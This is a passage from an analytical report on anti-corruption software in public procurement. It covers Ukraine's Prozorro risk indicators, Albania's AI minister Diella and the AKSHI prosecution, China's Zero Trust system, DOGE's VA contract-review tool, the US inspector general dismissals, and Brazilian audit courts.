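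To fine an official, auditors need the person's date of birth, address and identification number. Prozorro holds only the details in officials' electronic signatures, so the auditors have to request this information from the buyer they have just accused. In 2019 the service's headquarters sent 93 such requests, and 42 buyers did not provide the information. Those buyers had left violations uncorrected in 69 purchases worth 755 million hryvnias (about $30 million). Since July 2023 it has been a crime to disobey the service's lawful demands, which may make buyers more cooperative.

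The fines were also small. Minor violations, such as faulty tender documents, cost an official 1,700 hryvnias (about $50). More serious ones, such as rejecting a bid without good reason, cost at least 25,500 (about $800). The 153 people fined in 2022 owed a total of 620,500 hryvnias, an average of about 4,100 each. If no fine was below the legal minimum, at most 15 of them were fined for a serious violation. By the service's count, 441,730 hryvnias were collected. A contractor willing to pay €5,000 for a cover bid has little to fear from fines this small, especially since the official pays them, not the firm.

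Criminal cases are a separate route. In 2022 the service carried out 587 procurement inspections, which are more thorough than monitorings, and 146 of them followed a monitoring. Police and prosecutors opened 74 investigations based on inspection material. It is unclear how many of these investigations began with a monitoring, let alone with a software alert, or how many ended in a conviction.

### New rules for the queue

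In September 2024 the finance ministry approved a new procedure for using the indicators, *Порядок застосування автоматичних індикаторів ризиків* (2024). It covers direct contracts as well as tenders, and sets the order in which auditors take alerts. Each indicator has a high, medium or low priority. Purchases with at least one high-priority indicator come first, ranked by the total number of indicators that have fired, from four or more down to one. Purchases with several indicators but no high-priority ones come last.

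The head of the audit office still decides which purchases to check. If there are more risky purchases than the service has planned to check, the head may also consider their value, who is paying for them and what they are for. The procedure does not require a written reason for passing over a purchase at the top of the list.

It does make such omissions easier to find. Under the accompanying *Методика визначення автоматичних індикаторів ризиків* (2024), the software must record when an indicator fired and when the purchase appeared in the auditors' account. In 2022 Prozorro had said it was technically impossible to provide a history of the queue. An outside reviewer with access to these records could list the highest-ranked purchases that nobody opened and check whether they had anything in common.

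Prozorro must also revise how it calculates an indicator when the audit service asks in writing. That should help with errors such as the missing public holidays, though Aleksandrov complained about inflexibility in 2025, after this change.

Late that year the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch and Prozorro added two indicators for changes made after a contract is signed. One flags any contract with three or more amendments. The other flags contracts amended at least twice to "improve quality", a justification that can cover almost anything. In their first two weeks the indicators produced 4,195 flags on contracts worth about €790 million.

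Auditors could not have followed up alerts at that rate. According to Transparency International Ukraine, the service monitored nearly 11,000 purchases in 2025, or about 420 every two weeks. The first two weeks probably included a backlog of older contracts, so alerts may have slowed since. StateWatch reports no monitorings or penalties from the alerts.

Its examples also show why a person has to read the amendments. The agency that buys food and fuel for the army had 26 contracts, worth 23.4 billion hryvnias, that each had at least two "quality" amendments. Most of these amendments changed bank details, tax codes or other administrative information, so the justification was false but the change may have been harmless. The state forestry company amended its fuel contracts 11 times, and their total value fell from 1 billion to 946 million hryvnias. At a subsidiary of the state railway, the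 cost of diesel rose from a planned 1.46 billion hryvnias to 1.53 billion, alongside five amendments.

Even the simplest red flag would mark more tenders than auditors could check. Ukraine's Accounting Chamber, an external audit office, found in *Звіт про результати аналізу щорічного звіту* (2026) that 146,600 of the 179,260 tenders held under the wartime procedure in 2025 had only one bidder. The chamber regards this as a sign that the procurement system is not working. It may well be right, but an indicator that marks 82% of tenders doesn't help auditors choose which ones to examine, and the service would need about 13 years to monitor them all.

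Auditors still cannot monitor purchases made through Prozorro's electronic catalogue, which accounted for nearly half of competitive purchases in 2025. Catalogue purchases and defence framework agreements together made up 12.4% of the estimated value of everything on the platform.

The government adopted a plan in 2025 to strengthen procurement oversight by 2027. Transparency International Ukraine's *Annual report 2025* (2026) credits the group's research with persuading the audit service to do more preventive monitoring. But the group's review of the year still found too little prevention and too little focus on risks and serious violations. The group wants a clear list of ways to correct a violation and better records of whether buyers do so. The Accounting Chamber reports that Prozorro completed only four of its ten planned improvements to the platform. It also criticises the economy ministry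 for omitting from its annual report problems that the auditors had raised, including the overuse of direct contracts and the limits on auditors' access to information.

Parliament passed a new procurement law on 27 May 2026. It introduces new procedures, allows fewer exemptions and changes the rules on amending contracts. The law could cause the same problem as the 2022 changes if the finance ministry and Prozorro do not update the indicators in time. The two new indicators for amendments may be among the first to need revision.

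It is unclear whether auditors now rely on the indicators more, because the last full year of published figures on their grounds for monitoring seems to be 2022. An opinion article in the Kyiv Independent reports 12,191 monitorings, probably for 2024, with violations in about 8,000 of them, or 66%, the same share as in 2022. These figures do not show how many of those cases began with an alert.

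## Who builds the system, and who can switch it off?

Ukraine's auditors relied on a queue of alerts that another state body ran, and the two bodies argued about whether it worked. In Albania, prosecutors are looking at the agency that built Diella, the government's best-known anti-corruption software. They suspect the agency's heads of helping to rig its own tenders. Nobody has shown that anyone tampered with Diella, and it does not seem to have played any part in awarding contracts yet, but the case matters because the suspects controlled the agency that built it.

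### A chatbot becomes a minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helps people navigate the site and obtain official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, according to Gerli's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Anti-Corruption* (2026).

On 11 September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would become the minister for public procurement and help make Albania "a country where public tenders are 100% free of corruption". The constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. The law firm Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) reports that observers saw the appointment as symbolic for that reason.

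The original plan was for Diella to assess bids and award contracts itself. No human minister was responsible for it, so it would "report" directly to Rama. Gerli found that the government had not disclosed a timetable, Diella's training data, its technical specifications or any evaluation of its effects.

An official speech on the Albanian Government's website describes a smaller role for Diella. It would collect information about bidders from more than 40 public registries, and the competent commission would use this to make the final decision. Diella would then be assisting the people who award contracts, whereas an algorithmic watchdog checks their work. However, Rama has also said that Diella will eventually help to monitor state purchases.

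### What has Diella done in procurement?

Tirfax News reported that in spring 2025, before Diella became a minister, Rama said AI would power 95% of the procurement process by 2026 and that he expected the system to be fully operational by the end of that year.

In January 2026 Diella was still helping people apply for public services, and the government expected it to start assessing bids soon, according to a New York Times report retold by the Kosovo news site Koha in *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*. In May, *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy brief for the European Movement in Albania, argued that the government's ambition had outpaced the legal, institutional and technical foundations it needed. In August the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption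 investigation* (IntelliNews, 2026).

The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, gave the next date. In September 2026, the government's Media and Information Agency reported in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* that she aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027. On 7 October, Abc News reported in the headline of *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* that she had said it would start "within autumn". Either the plan had been brought forward by a year or the headline omitted the word "next".

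In November Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology would support every step, but people would keep making the decisions. The public broadcaster announced the same day that a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella in procurement (Kokonozi 2026, *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

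Koha cites one contrary claim, from a December 2025 analysis by the German Council on Foreign Relations, that the AI ministry had already made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. This is hard to believe, because a minister was still announcing the introduction of AI nine months later. None of these reports and announcements names a tender that Diella assessed, a bidder it rejected or an alert it sent.

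### The case against the agency's leaders

On 16 December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) took action against eight people, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). A court put AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest.

Prosecutors allege that two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, led a criminal group that fixed AKSHI's tenders. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that the group is accused of forcing firms to withdraw complaints about tenders so that the chosen companies would keep their contracts. Three other businessmen are suspected of issuing false invoices or only pretending to compete for tenders. Another suspect was deputy head of crime investigation in the Tirana police.

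*Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (Tirana Times, 2026) reports that the investigation covers 19 purchases worth up to about €59 million in total. Some of AKSHI's procurement is a state secret. IntelliNews, summarising reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of journalists, says that prosecutors suspect kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders.

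No court has ruled on whether any of this is true. As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted anyone. A court had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeal court overturned some of the measures prosecutors had requested.

The two alleged leaders avoided arrest for months. French police caught Beqiraj in July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power station. Albanian police arrested Agasi in the port of Durrës on 26 August, and two days later the special court confirmed his detention. His lawyer said prosecutors had added a charge of passive corruption, which usually means taking bribes (*Pas 8 muajsh në arrati, GJKKO konfirmon masën “arrest me burg* (2026)).

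The High Court replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report to the police twice a month. She reported under the new terms on 3 November and remains under investigation, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*.

The inquiry has widened to include people who may have helped Agasi hide. A court put Vlora Hyseni, the former head of the state intelligence service, under house arrest on suspicion of passing state information to Agasi, and a former head of the forensic police is in jail on suspicion of leaking secret documents (*Ndihmuan Ergys Agasin në arrati* (2026)). On 4 December an appeal court ordered the release of Agasi's cousin Enio, who is accused of removing expensive wines from a businessman's cellar (*Apeli i Posaçëm revokon “Arrestin në burg” për Enio Agasin* (2026)).

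A separate political allegation against Agasi has much less evidence behind it. Arben Ahmetaj, a former deputy prime minister, has accused him of acting as a go-between for criminal groups and Rama, which Agasi has denied. Tirana Times stresses that this claim is not part of the prosecutors' case and that the investigation has not established it.

### What could a captured builder do?

Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Even if a court convicts everyone accused of rigging AKSHI's purchases, Diella's code could still be sound.

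But AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority, as Tirana Times notes in another report, and it runs much of the government's digital infrastructure. If the allegations are true, the people who ran the anti-corruption software were working with a group that fixed tenders. This would meet the definition of capture, at least for the agency. It would not establish whether they would have used Diella to protect the scheme, and so far they have had little opportunity to do so.

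Under the government's plan, firms would no longer hand in their own tax and licence certificates. Diella would collect the information from the registries instead. According to the speech on the Albanian Government's website, officials would then be unable to manipulate businesses' documents. In the invented town, a committee member who wanted to help the director's friend could no longer claim that a rival's certificate was missing.

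Someone able to change the registry entry, or the program that fetches it, could still make the certificate disappear in any tender in the country. The commission would make the final decision, but from a file the software had assembled. A suspicious member would have to check the registries directly, which is the work Diella is supposed to save.

A watchdog might also have noticed little of the alleged scheme. A firm that withdraws its complaint after a threat leaves a record much like that of a firm that has changed its mind, and having fewer complaints makes the tender look cleaner. Software could look for buyers where complaints against them are often withdrawn, but somebody would have to write that test, and a tool that reads only public notices would miss the secret contracts. Prosecutors in a separate unit, which Albania created in 2019, brought the suspicion to light.

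### China's "Zero Trust"

In 2019 the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that some Chinese local governments had switched off a system that was catching corrupt officials. Chen's article, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, is the source of most later accounts. It relies largely on unnamed researchers and officials.

By this account, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's discipline bodies developed Zero Trust together. It could use more than 150 protected databases to map an official's relatives and friends and look for unusual events, such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in a friend's name. It then calculated the chance that an event involved corruption and alerted the authorities if the result passed a set level. To train the system, discipline officials spent many hours marking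 suspicious entries in the data.

The system had caught 8,721 government employees since 2012, for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. It operated in only 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country, mostly in poor places far from the centres of power. One researcher said the aim was to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful officials. The choice of sites therefore protected those officials even while the system was running.

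The researchers said that Mayang county, Huaihua city and Li county, all in Hunan province, had dropped the system. None of the local authorities answered the newspaper's questions. The newspaper asked in its headline whether the system was "being turned off for being too efficient", and later writers have repeated the idea. Gerli, for example, cites the article as suggesting that the authorities deactivated the system because it was "too effective".

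The article's numbers don't show that Zero Trust was unusually effective. China disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees over roughly the same years. If these cases had been spread evenly, 1% of the country would have had about 14,000, more than the 8,721 credited to Zero Trust. The comparison is rough, because remote counties may have fewer employees and some may have joined the experiment late. Chen also gives no count of false positives, and doesn't say how many of the 8,721 cases would have been found by investigators anyway.

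The article gives several reasons why a local government might have given up the system. Officials disliked it, and one in Xiushui county, Jiangxi province, said nobody was willing to provide the data, though people usually complied "with a bit of pressure". No law or regulation authorised a computer to search the protected databases, so some officials questioned its right to do so. The system was also poor at explaining its conclusions, so an investigator who received a name and a probability still had to find out what the person did.

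The most clearly identified source in the article is Zhang Yi, a discipline official in Ningxiang, also in Hunan. Zhang said his agency was one of the few still using the system and was under "enormous pressure". His account supports the idea of resistance, but Ningxiang kept the system, so he can't explain why the other places dropped it.

The other two explanations, the missing legal authority and the unexplained results, have a similar weakness because they applied to every county in the experiment, including Xiushui, where the system was still running. They may have been the real reasons in Mayang, Huaihua and Li, if leaders there were more cautious. They may also have been convenient reasons for leaders who didn't want the system used on their own families, though both complaints would have been fair even if corrupt officials made them.

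Whatever happened in Hunan, Chinese agencies did not abandon such software, as the Jiangshan bribery case shows.

### Quieter ways to stop a watchdog

In 2016 CGU temporarily discontinued ALICE, Brazil's tender-screening tool, because of technical and organisational limitations, according to Borges and colleagues, who work at CGU. They credit its recovery to senior managers' support, better computing infrastructure and a commission of procurement experts who propose and validate its tests.

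The agency's own staff wrote this brief account nine years later, so it can't rule out other motives. But what happened next is consistent with an ordinary failure. CGU brought the tool back, expanded it and let outsiders receive its reports, which managers who wanted to get rid of it would hardly have done. The Federal Court of Accounts, which CGU doesn't control, also had the tool.

Borges and colleagues mention that the timing of ALICE's reports depends partly on the capacity of an email server. An official could weaken the system without touching its code, by turning down a request for a bigger server or moving two of its programmers to another project. Either decision would look like normal budgeting.

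Retiring a single test, as CGU does with those that perform worst, is even less visible. If a test for suspicious price increases sent 100 alerts last year and auditors confirmed five, there is a reasonable case for dropping it, but that case is much weaker if those five were the largest frauds of the year. Someone who wants to protect the firms involved can therefore argue for dropping the test by citing its low precision without mentioning how much money the frauds involved.

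A government can also decline to use a system that somebody else has built. The European Commission offers national authorities Arachne, a tool that scores EU-funded projects and contractors for risks such as fraud and conflicts of interest. The authorities supply the project data and have traditionally been free to decide whether to use the tool. In 2022 the Commission proposed making Arachne compulsory through a revision of the EU's Financial Regulation, and member states resisted. The regulation that the EU adopted in 2024 includes new duties to record and share data on who receives the money, but they do not apply until the programmes of the budget that begins in 2028.

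Hungary was less free to refuse because the EU was preparing to withhold funds over corruption risks. In 2022, its government committed to using Arachne systematically for EU money. That commitment is hard to verify, since an authority can open the tool for every project and still defeat it by uploading few details about subcontractors or by recording each warning as "checked" without looking into it.

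Governments that refuse to use Arachne may have honest reasons, such as having to enter data twice or having a national tool they consider better. They may also not want Brussels to look into their contractors, and outsiders can't tell from the refusal alone which reason applies.

### How to tell capture from ordinary failure

An AI watchdog can stop working because its software breaks, its funding runs out, or the only programmer who understood the code leaves. Gerli lists funding shortages, poor performance, regulatory barriers, internal resistance and outside disruption among the reasons why anti-corruption AI projects in the EU never get past the pilot stage. Since so many projects end for ordinary reasons, the end of one is weak evidence of capture.

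The timing of a shutdown can add to the evidence of capture. Suppose that 20 of every 100 shutdowns are due to capture, and that 60% of those come within six months of an alert about a powerful official. Suppose that 10% of ordinary shutdowns also do, by coincidence. Of every 100 shutdowns, 20 would then come soon after such an alert, 12 because of capture and 8 because of ordinary failures. The probability of capture for a shutdown with that timing is therefore 60% rather than 20%, which would justify an investigation but not a verdict.

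Better evidence comes from the pattern of what disappeared and from how people reacted:

| What to check | Ordinary failure | Capture |
|---|---|---|
| Which alerts stopped | Those that depend on the broken part, whoever is involved | Mostly those about certain people, firms or offices |
| Who made the decision | Technical staff or the usual budget holder | Someone whom the system covers, or an ally |
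| Reasons written at the time | Specific faults that others can reproduce | None, or reasons that apply equally to tools that stayed on |
| What happened next | Repair, replacement or a public explanation | Blocked repairs and lost records |

None of these checks is conclusive. A fault in one ministry's database can stop alerts about that ministry alone, and a manager may leave no written reasons out of laziness. Capture can also cause a real technical failure, as when a minister cuts the maintenance budget to protect a friend and the server fails a year later.

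An auditor can test a changed rule more directly by running the old and new versions of the software on the same tenders and comparing the results. Suppose the old version flags 40 tenders from one party's towns and 40 from another's, while the new version flags 38 from the first party's towns and 10 from the second's. Since the tenders are identical, only the new rule can explain the difference. The auditor then has to read the 30 alerts lost from the second party's towns. If nearly all were false positives about, say, a type of framework agreement that those towns use, the change was sensible. If they include the contracts that auditors would most want to see, somebody has to explain who asked for the change.

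This test needs copies of the old software and data, kept where the people under suspicion can't delete them. Outsiders have neither for Zero Trust. Even a dated list of alerts from the three Hunan localities, with the rank of each person flagged, would help show whether the system had begun to flag senior officials shortly before its removal. The written orders to remove it would also help.

No tender in Albania is known to have gone through Diella, so there is nothing to replay. When the government starts using it, a useful record would show what each registry contained at the time, what the software passed to the commission, and who had permission to change either. An investigator could then check a sample of rejected bidders to see whether the registries matched the file. The speech includes a promise that nothing will come out of the system without a trace. The value of that promise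 will depend on who keeps the traces, since AKSHI's staff could presumably edit records that only AKSHI holds.

The power to switch off a system can also protect the people it monitors. SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, ended after critics objected to its poor performance, secrecy, intrusion on privacy and risk of discrimination. Most of the people it could flag were ordinary residents with little power over the government, so capture by those it monitored is an unlikely explanation for its end. If nobody had been able to stop it, those residents would have remained exposed to its mistakes.

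## Can those in power choose whom the system examines?

A government can influence whom a watchdog examines by choosing which bodies and people its software covers, what the software flags as suspicious, or which alerts investigators pursue. Ukraine's auditors, for example, have wide freedom to choose which purchases they check.

Suppose a country's governing party and opposition each run 100 towns, and each side has 20 dishonest mayors. The government could restrict the watchdog to towns with large debts, knowing that the opposition runs most of them. It could add a red flag for a type of contract that opposition towns often use. Or it could leave the software alone and appoint a chief auditor who opens only the opposition's files. Every mayor who then goes to prison may be guilty, in which case a court reviewing the convictions will find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, someone has to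 look for the governing party's 20 dishonest mayors among the unopened cases.

### China's orders from the centre

In February 2026 China's central planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and seven other agencies issued guidelines on using AI in public tenders. According to Reuters, the guidelines call for systems that flag irregularities in tender documents and bids, supervise the committees that evaluate bids, and look for signs of bid rigging that the authorities can follow up. *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding* (Zhu, 2026) reports that selected provinces and cities had to start using the systems that year.

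The official reason for using AI is that corruption has become harder to find. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026), in the state-run China Daily, reports that President Xi Jinping called for new methods to detect corrupt practices promptly and identify them accurately. Officials may now take payment in virtual currency, or years after the favour. Wang Conghu, who studies procurement at Renmin University, gives a practical reason in ifeng's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026). Regulators used to depend largely on complaints, and the paper bids for a large project could fill a truck, so few people would search ten years of bids without a tip.

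The best-documented success is the Jiangshan lighting case, which began with the winner's unusually high marks. In November 2025 a court sentenced the go-between, Feng Jiang, to two and a half years in prison for bribery. Investigators had also rechecked other projects Feng took part in and found that in 2020 Feng had written a specification to suit one company's product and taken more than 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) for it.

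A second case, from the city of Wugang in Hunan province, involves the same trick as the Czech contracts priced just below the legal limit. Construction projects there worth more than 4 million yuan need an open tender. A local model flagged two contracts, worth 3.25 million and 2.77 million yuan, for the side lanes of a single road. They had the same owner, location, type of work and source of funds, and started at almost the same time. The authorities opened an investigation into three people, including the chairman and the general manager of the state-owned company in charge.

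The larger figures are harder to interpret. A model in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, has scanned more than 200,000 bid documents and given police "technical support" in 324 cases of bid rigging. That wording does not show how many of the cases began with the model, and ifeng does not report how many honest firms the model flagged. Shanghai's platform has rechecked 12,000 past construction projects since its trial began in May 2026, but 吕 does not say how many violations the platform found. In September, Anhui ordered a review of every construction project since 2021.

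The city of Jingmen in Hubei province is a rare case with figures for both alerts and results. Its party inspection office built 43 models, which flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries and produced 85 leads, or about one for every 46 entries. The figures come from an essay on a nationalist website, translated in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* (Cowhig, 2026). Most of the other 3,800 entries were probably false positives, but the totals would be the same if inspectors had dismissed some of them to protect friends.

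### Who is missing from the Chinese cases?

Many of the people in these accounts are minor officials. The translated essay describes a village financial administrator, the deputy director of a nursing home and a former deputy bureau director in a city district. But data analysis has also helped convict Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, whom a court sentenced in 2025 to 14 years for bribery. According to ifeng, technology also helped expose Yao Qian, a former department head at the national securities regulator, who took 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether.

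The wider anti-corruption campaign, most of which has nothing to do with AI, reaches even more senior officials. In 2024 the authorities placed 56 high-ranking officials under investigation, 25% more than the year before, according to a 2025 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The campaign has also brought down two former defence ministers. High rank alone therefore does not protect an official, though being close to the top leaders might.

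Some observers suspect that the campaign removes the leadership's rivals and spares its allies. RSIS gives some reason to take this seriously. Several senior officials faced charges of political disloyalty as well as corruption, and RSIS links the military investigations to Xi's reassertion of political control. But a list of fallen officials can't show whether the campaign targets rivals, because if corruption is common, most rivals will be corrupt and even an impartial campaign will catch some of them.

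As with Ukraine's tenders, a fair test would compare cases that look equally suspicious. Suppose software flags 1,000 officials with personal ties to the leadership and 1,000 similar officials without them. If investigators open files on 5% of the first group and 20% of the second, the ties probably offer protection. Researchers who knew only that 50 connected and 200 unconnected officials were investigated couldn't rule out that the software had flagged fewer connected officials. The Chinese accounts report documents scanned and cases solved, but not which officials' alerts investigators dropped.

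Central control also has an advantage, because it can reduce capture by local officials. County leaders could resist Zero Trust, the earlier Chinese system, partly because no law authorised it. An order from Beijing makes it harder for a county to refuse to run checks on its own tenders. But the same order makes political steering from above easier, because it gives the centre more power over what the software looks for and who receives the results. Cowhig similarly says that the outcome depends on who controls the data and who sets the criteria.

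Some Chinese scholars have warned about misuse too. Yang Weidong, a law professor quoted in China Daily, considers preventing the abuse of information as important as fighting corruption. Wang has noticed that some tender organisers now hesitate to hold even ordinary meetings with companies.

### The "munchable" contracts

The Chinese agencies have not published the criteria their models use, but American reporters obtained the full instructions for a tool that the Trump administration used in 2025. The tool searched for contracts to cancel, not for fraud, so it was not strictly an algorithmic watchdog, but it worked much like one, reading contracts and marking some for people to check.

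In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had tens of thousands of contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, sent the VA a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who had no experience of government or health care. He finished the first version of a tool for reviewing the contracts on his second day, using AI to write some of the code. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, published an account of the tool in June 2025.

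The software gave a language model the first 10,000 characters (about 2,500 words) of each contract. The model first extracted basic facts such as the contract's number and value. It then went through the same text again to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could do without. Its instructions were to spare "direct patient care" and to mark diversity programmes, various "soft services" and work that VA staff could easily do. Lavingia gave the list to VA employees, with the munchable contracts at the top.

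The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct values were available in public databases. It marked internet connections for VA offices on the grounds that they were "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. It also marked a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had found none of the basic facts about that contract and classified the work as administrative without them.

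Some of these mistakes came from an old model and too little text. A newer model that read whole contracts would probably avoid many of them, but it would still have to follow the instructions. ProPublica analyzed the prompts and found that the only clarifications responding to earlier errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to mark. Lavingia thought one of these clarifications probably followed a complaint from a DOGE colleague that the tool was not "aggressive enough". Nobody seems to have made similar corrections for contracts the model had marked wrongly. If developers correct only for missed contracts, each new version will mark more contracts, whether or not more of them are wasteful.

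The tool also classified many audit and compliance contracts as soft services. In one case, its output described the work as essential for accurate medical records and billing but still labeled it "munchable". An instruction to keep only what directly helps patients will weaken the VA's financial controls because it excludes auditing, though nothing suggests that anybody at DOGE wanted that result.

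ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all. It is unclear how many of those decisions the tool influenced, since the department had begun cancelling contracts before Lavingia arrived. Two senators complained that the VA had given them a list of cancellations "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", ProPublica later reported.

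The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". He said VA contracting experts and senior staff checked each decision several times, and that the department would not end services to veterans without a contingency plan. Lavingia admitted mistakes, but said that VA staff had corrected the wrong values and that no contract ended "without human review".

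How well this review protected good contracts depended on the time and information the reviewers had. Before Lavingia's tool existed, one employee had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. In that space, a reviewer might explain what a ceiling lift is for but would have trouble explaining why an outside firm should maintain it.

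The case shows that an administration can write its priorities into a tool's criteria, but not that this administration used the tool against opponents. The instruction to mark diversity programmes was openly political, but the tool marked very few contracts on that basis, probably because the first few pages of a contract seldom mention such programmes.

### Was AI used to search for disloyalty?

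A more serious allegation rests on a single news report, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on U.S. federal workers, sources say* (April 2025). It cited two people with knowledge of the matter, who said Trump administration officials had told some government employees that DOGE was using AI to monitor communications in at least one agency, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for hostility to the president and his agenda. A third source said staff had heard that the search was for "anti-Trump or anti-Musk language".

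Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using AI in this way. The sources described what officials had told employees, and the officials could have exaggerated to frighten people. According to one source, a manager warned staff to be careful what they said, typed and did. Such a warning could silence critics even if the software did not exist.

The EPA said it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it for personnel decisions made with DOGE. It did not directly say whether it was using AI to monitor workers. EPIC, an American privacy group, requested records from the EPA, the VA and DOGE to find out who was watching employees and with what systems.

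If the report is true, this is a much clearer example of political steering than the VA tool. Software that can search staff emails for signs of a bribe can also search them for criticism of the president, and the change may require only a new sentence in its instructions. People who can see only the number of alerts would not notice the change.

### The dismissal of the inspectors general

In the United States, inspectors general investigate such programmes as part of their job. Congress created the posts in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to look for fraud, waste and abuse in federal agencies. Inspectors general work inside the agencies but also report to Congress. By law, the president must give Congress 30 days' written notice and detailed reasons before removing one.

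On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing either. A two-sentence email cited "changing priorities". Eight sued, including Michael Missal, the VA's inspector general, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Missal lost access to the department's offices and computers less than two months before Lavingia wrote the contract tool there. Nothing links the two events, and the inspector general's office continued to exist. But the person who would have decided whether to examine the tool knew how easily the president had removed Missal.

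In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law, writing, "That much is obvious." But she refused to put the eight inspectors back in office, Spector reported for Reuters, because Trump could lawfully remove them again after giving Congress the required notice and reasons. The protection was limited from the start, because the law gives Congress a month to object but does not let it keep an inspector whom the president wants to remove.

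One argument for letting presidents choose is that voters can remove a president but not an inspector general, so an inspector whom nobody can dismiss may answer to no one. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, argued in a brief that the Constitution lets the president dismiss inspectors general at will, and that reinstating those dismissed would make the executive branch less accountable. But inspectors investigate the president's own administration, and if the president can dismiss them without giving reasons, voters may never learn what they would have found.

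Judge Reyes left the remaining claims open until the Supreme Court decided whether Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. On 29 June 2026 the court ruled 6–3 that he could, overturning a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). The ruling did not concern inspectors general, and their case was still listed as open in July. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) explain in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* that the decision leaves unclear which lower-ranking officials Congress can still protect. One district judge has since ruled that Congress can protect at least some of them, but the administration disputes this.

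### Does it matter who appoints the auditor?

The Chinese and American cases don't show how often investigators favour their political allies, but this can be measured in Brazil's state audit courts because they assign cases by lottery. These courts are audit offices with some of the powers of a court, and they are run by officials called councillors. They judge the accounts of Brazil's municipalities every year, and at least one court has used Alice 360's overpricing alerts.

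A court has seven councillors. The state legislature picks four, usually with few restrictions. The governor picks one freely, one from a shortlist of career auditors and one from a shortlist of public prosecutors. When a seat is empty, a career auditor whom no politician has appointed may fill in. Councillors keep their posts until retirement age, and politicians cannot remove them. According to a Brazilian campaign group, 60% of councillors had held elected office before joining, and 17% were relatives of politicians.

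Professional staff examine each town's accounts and pass the evidence to a councillor chosen by lottery, who recommends that the court approve or reject the accounts. The other councillors rarely disagree. *Can Politicians Police Themselves?* (Hidalgo, Canello and Lima-de-Oliveira, 2016) covers 22,542 of these cases from six states between 2000 and 2009. The courts rejected about 25% of the accounts, but some councillors rejected fewer than 5% and others more than 70%.

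Councillors were randomly assigned to the towns they judged, so differences between groups of councillors should come from the councillors, not the towns. In the table, "political appointees" are the councillors whom governors or legislatures chose freely, and "career officials" are the auditors and prosecutors. A negative number means that the first group rejected fewer accounts.

| Comparison | Difference in rejection rate (percentage points) |
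|---|---|
| Political appointees and all career officials | −2.3 |
| Political appointees judging mayors of the party that appointed them, and those judging other mayors | −4.0 |
| Career officials appointed by a governor, and unappointed career auditors | −3.4 |
| Political appointees and unappointed career auditors | −4.6 |
| Political appointees judging mayors of the party that appointed them, and unappointed career auditors | −9.3 |

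The first difference is small, and it doesn't prove that the political appointees were wrong, because nobody independently checked which accounts deserved rejection. A former mayor may understand better than an auditor why a small town missed a deadline. But that doesn't explain the four-point advantage for mayors of the appointing party. Councillors were assigned by lottery, so the accounts that went to a friendly councillor should have been no better on average.

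Governors had to choose some councillors from shortlists of three qualified auditors, a rule meant to limit political influence, but these councillors behaved almost exactly like political appointees. This may be partly because governors picked the auditors who were most lenient toward mayors. Career auditors who later received an appointment had rejected 37% of the accounts they judged as substitutes, compared with 45% for those who were never appointed.

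Hidalgo and colleagues had not planned the last two comparisons in the table, so these are less certain. All the comparisons with unappointed auditors also rely on only three of the six states. Still, a gap of 9.3 points would be large, more than a third of the average rejection rate.

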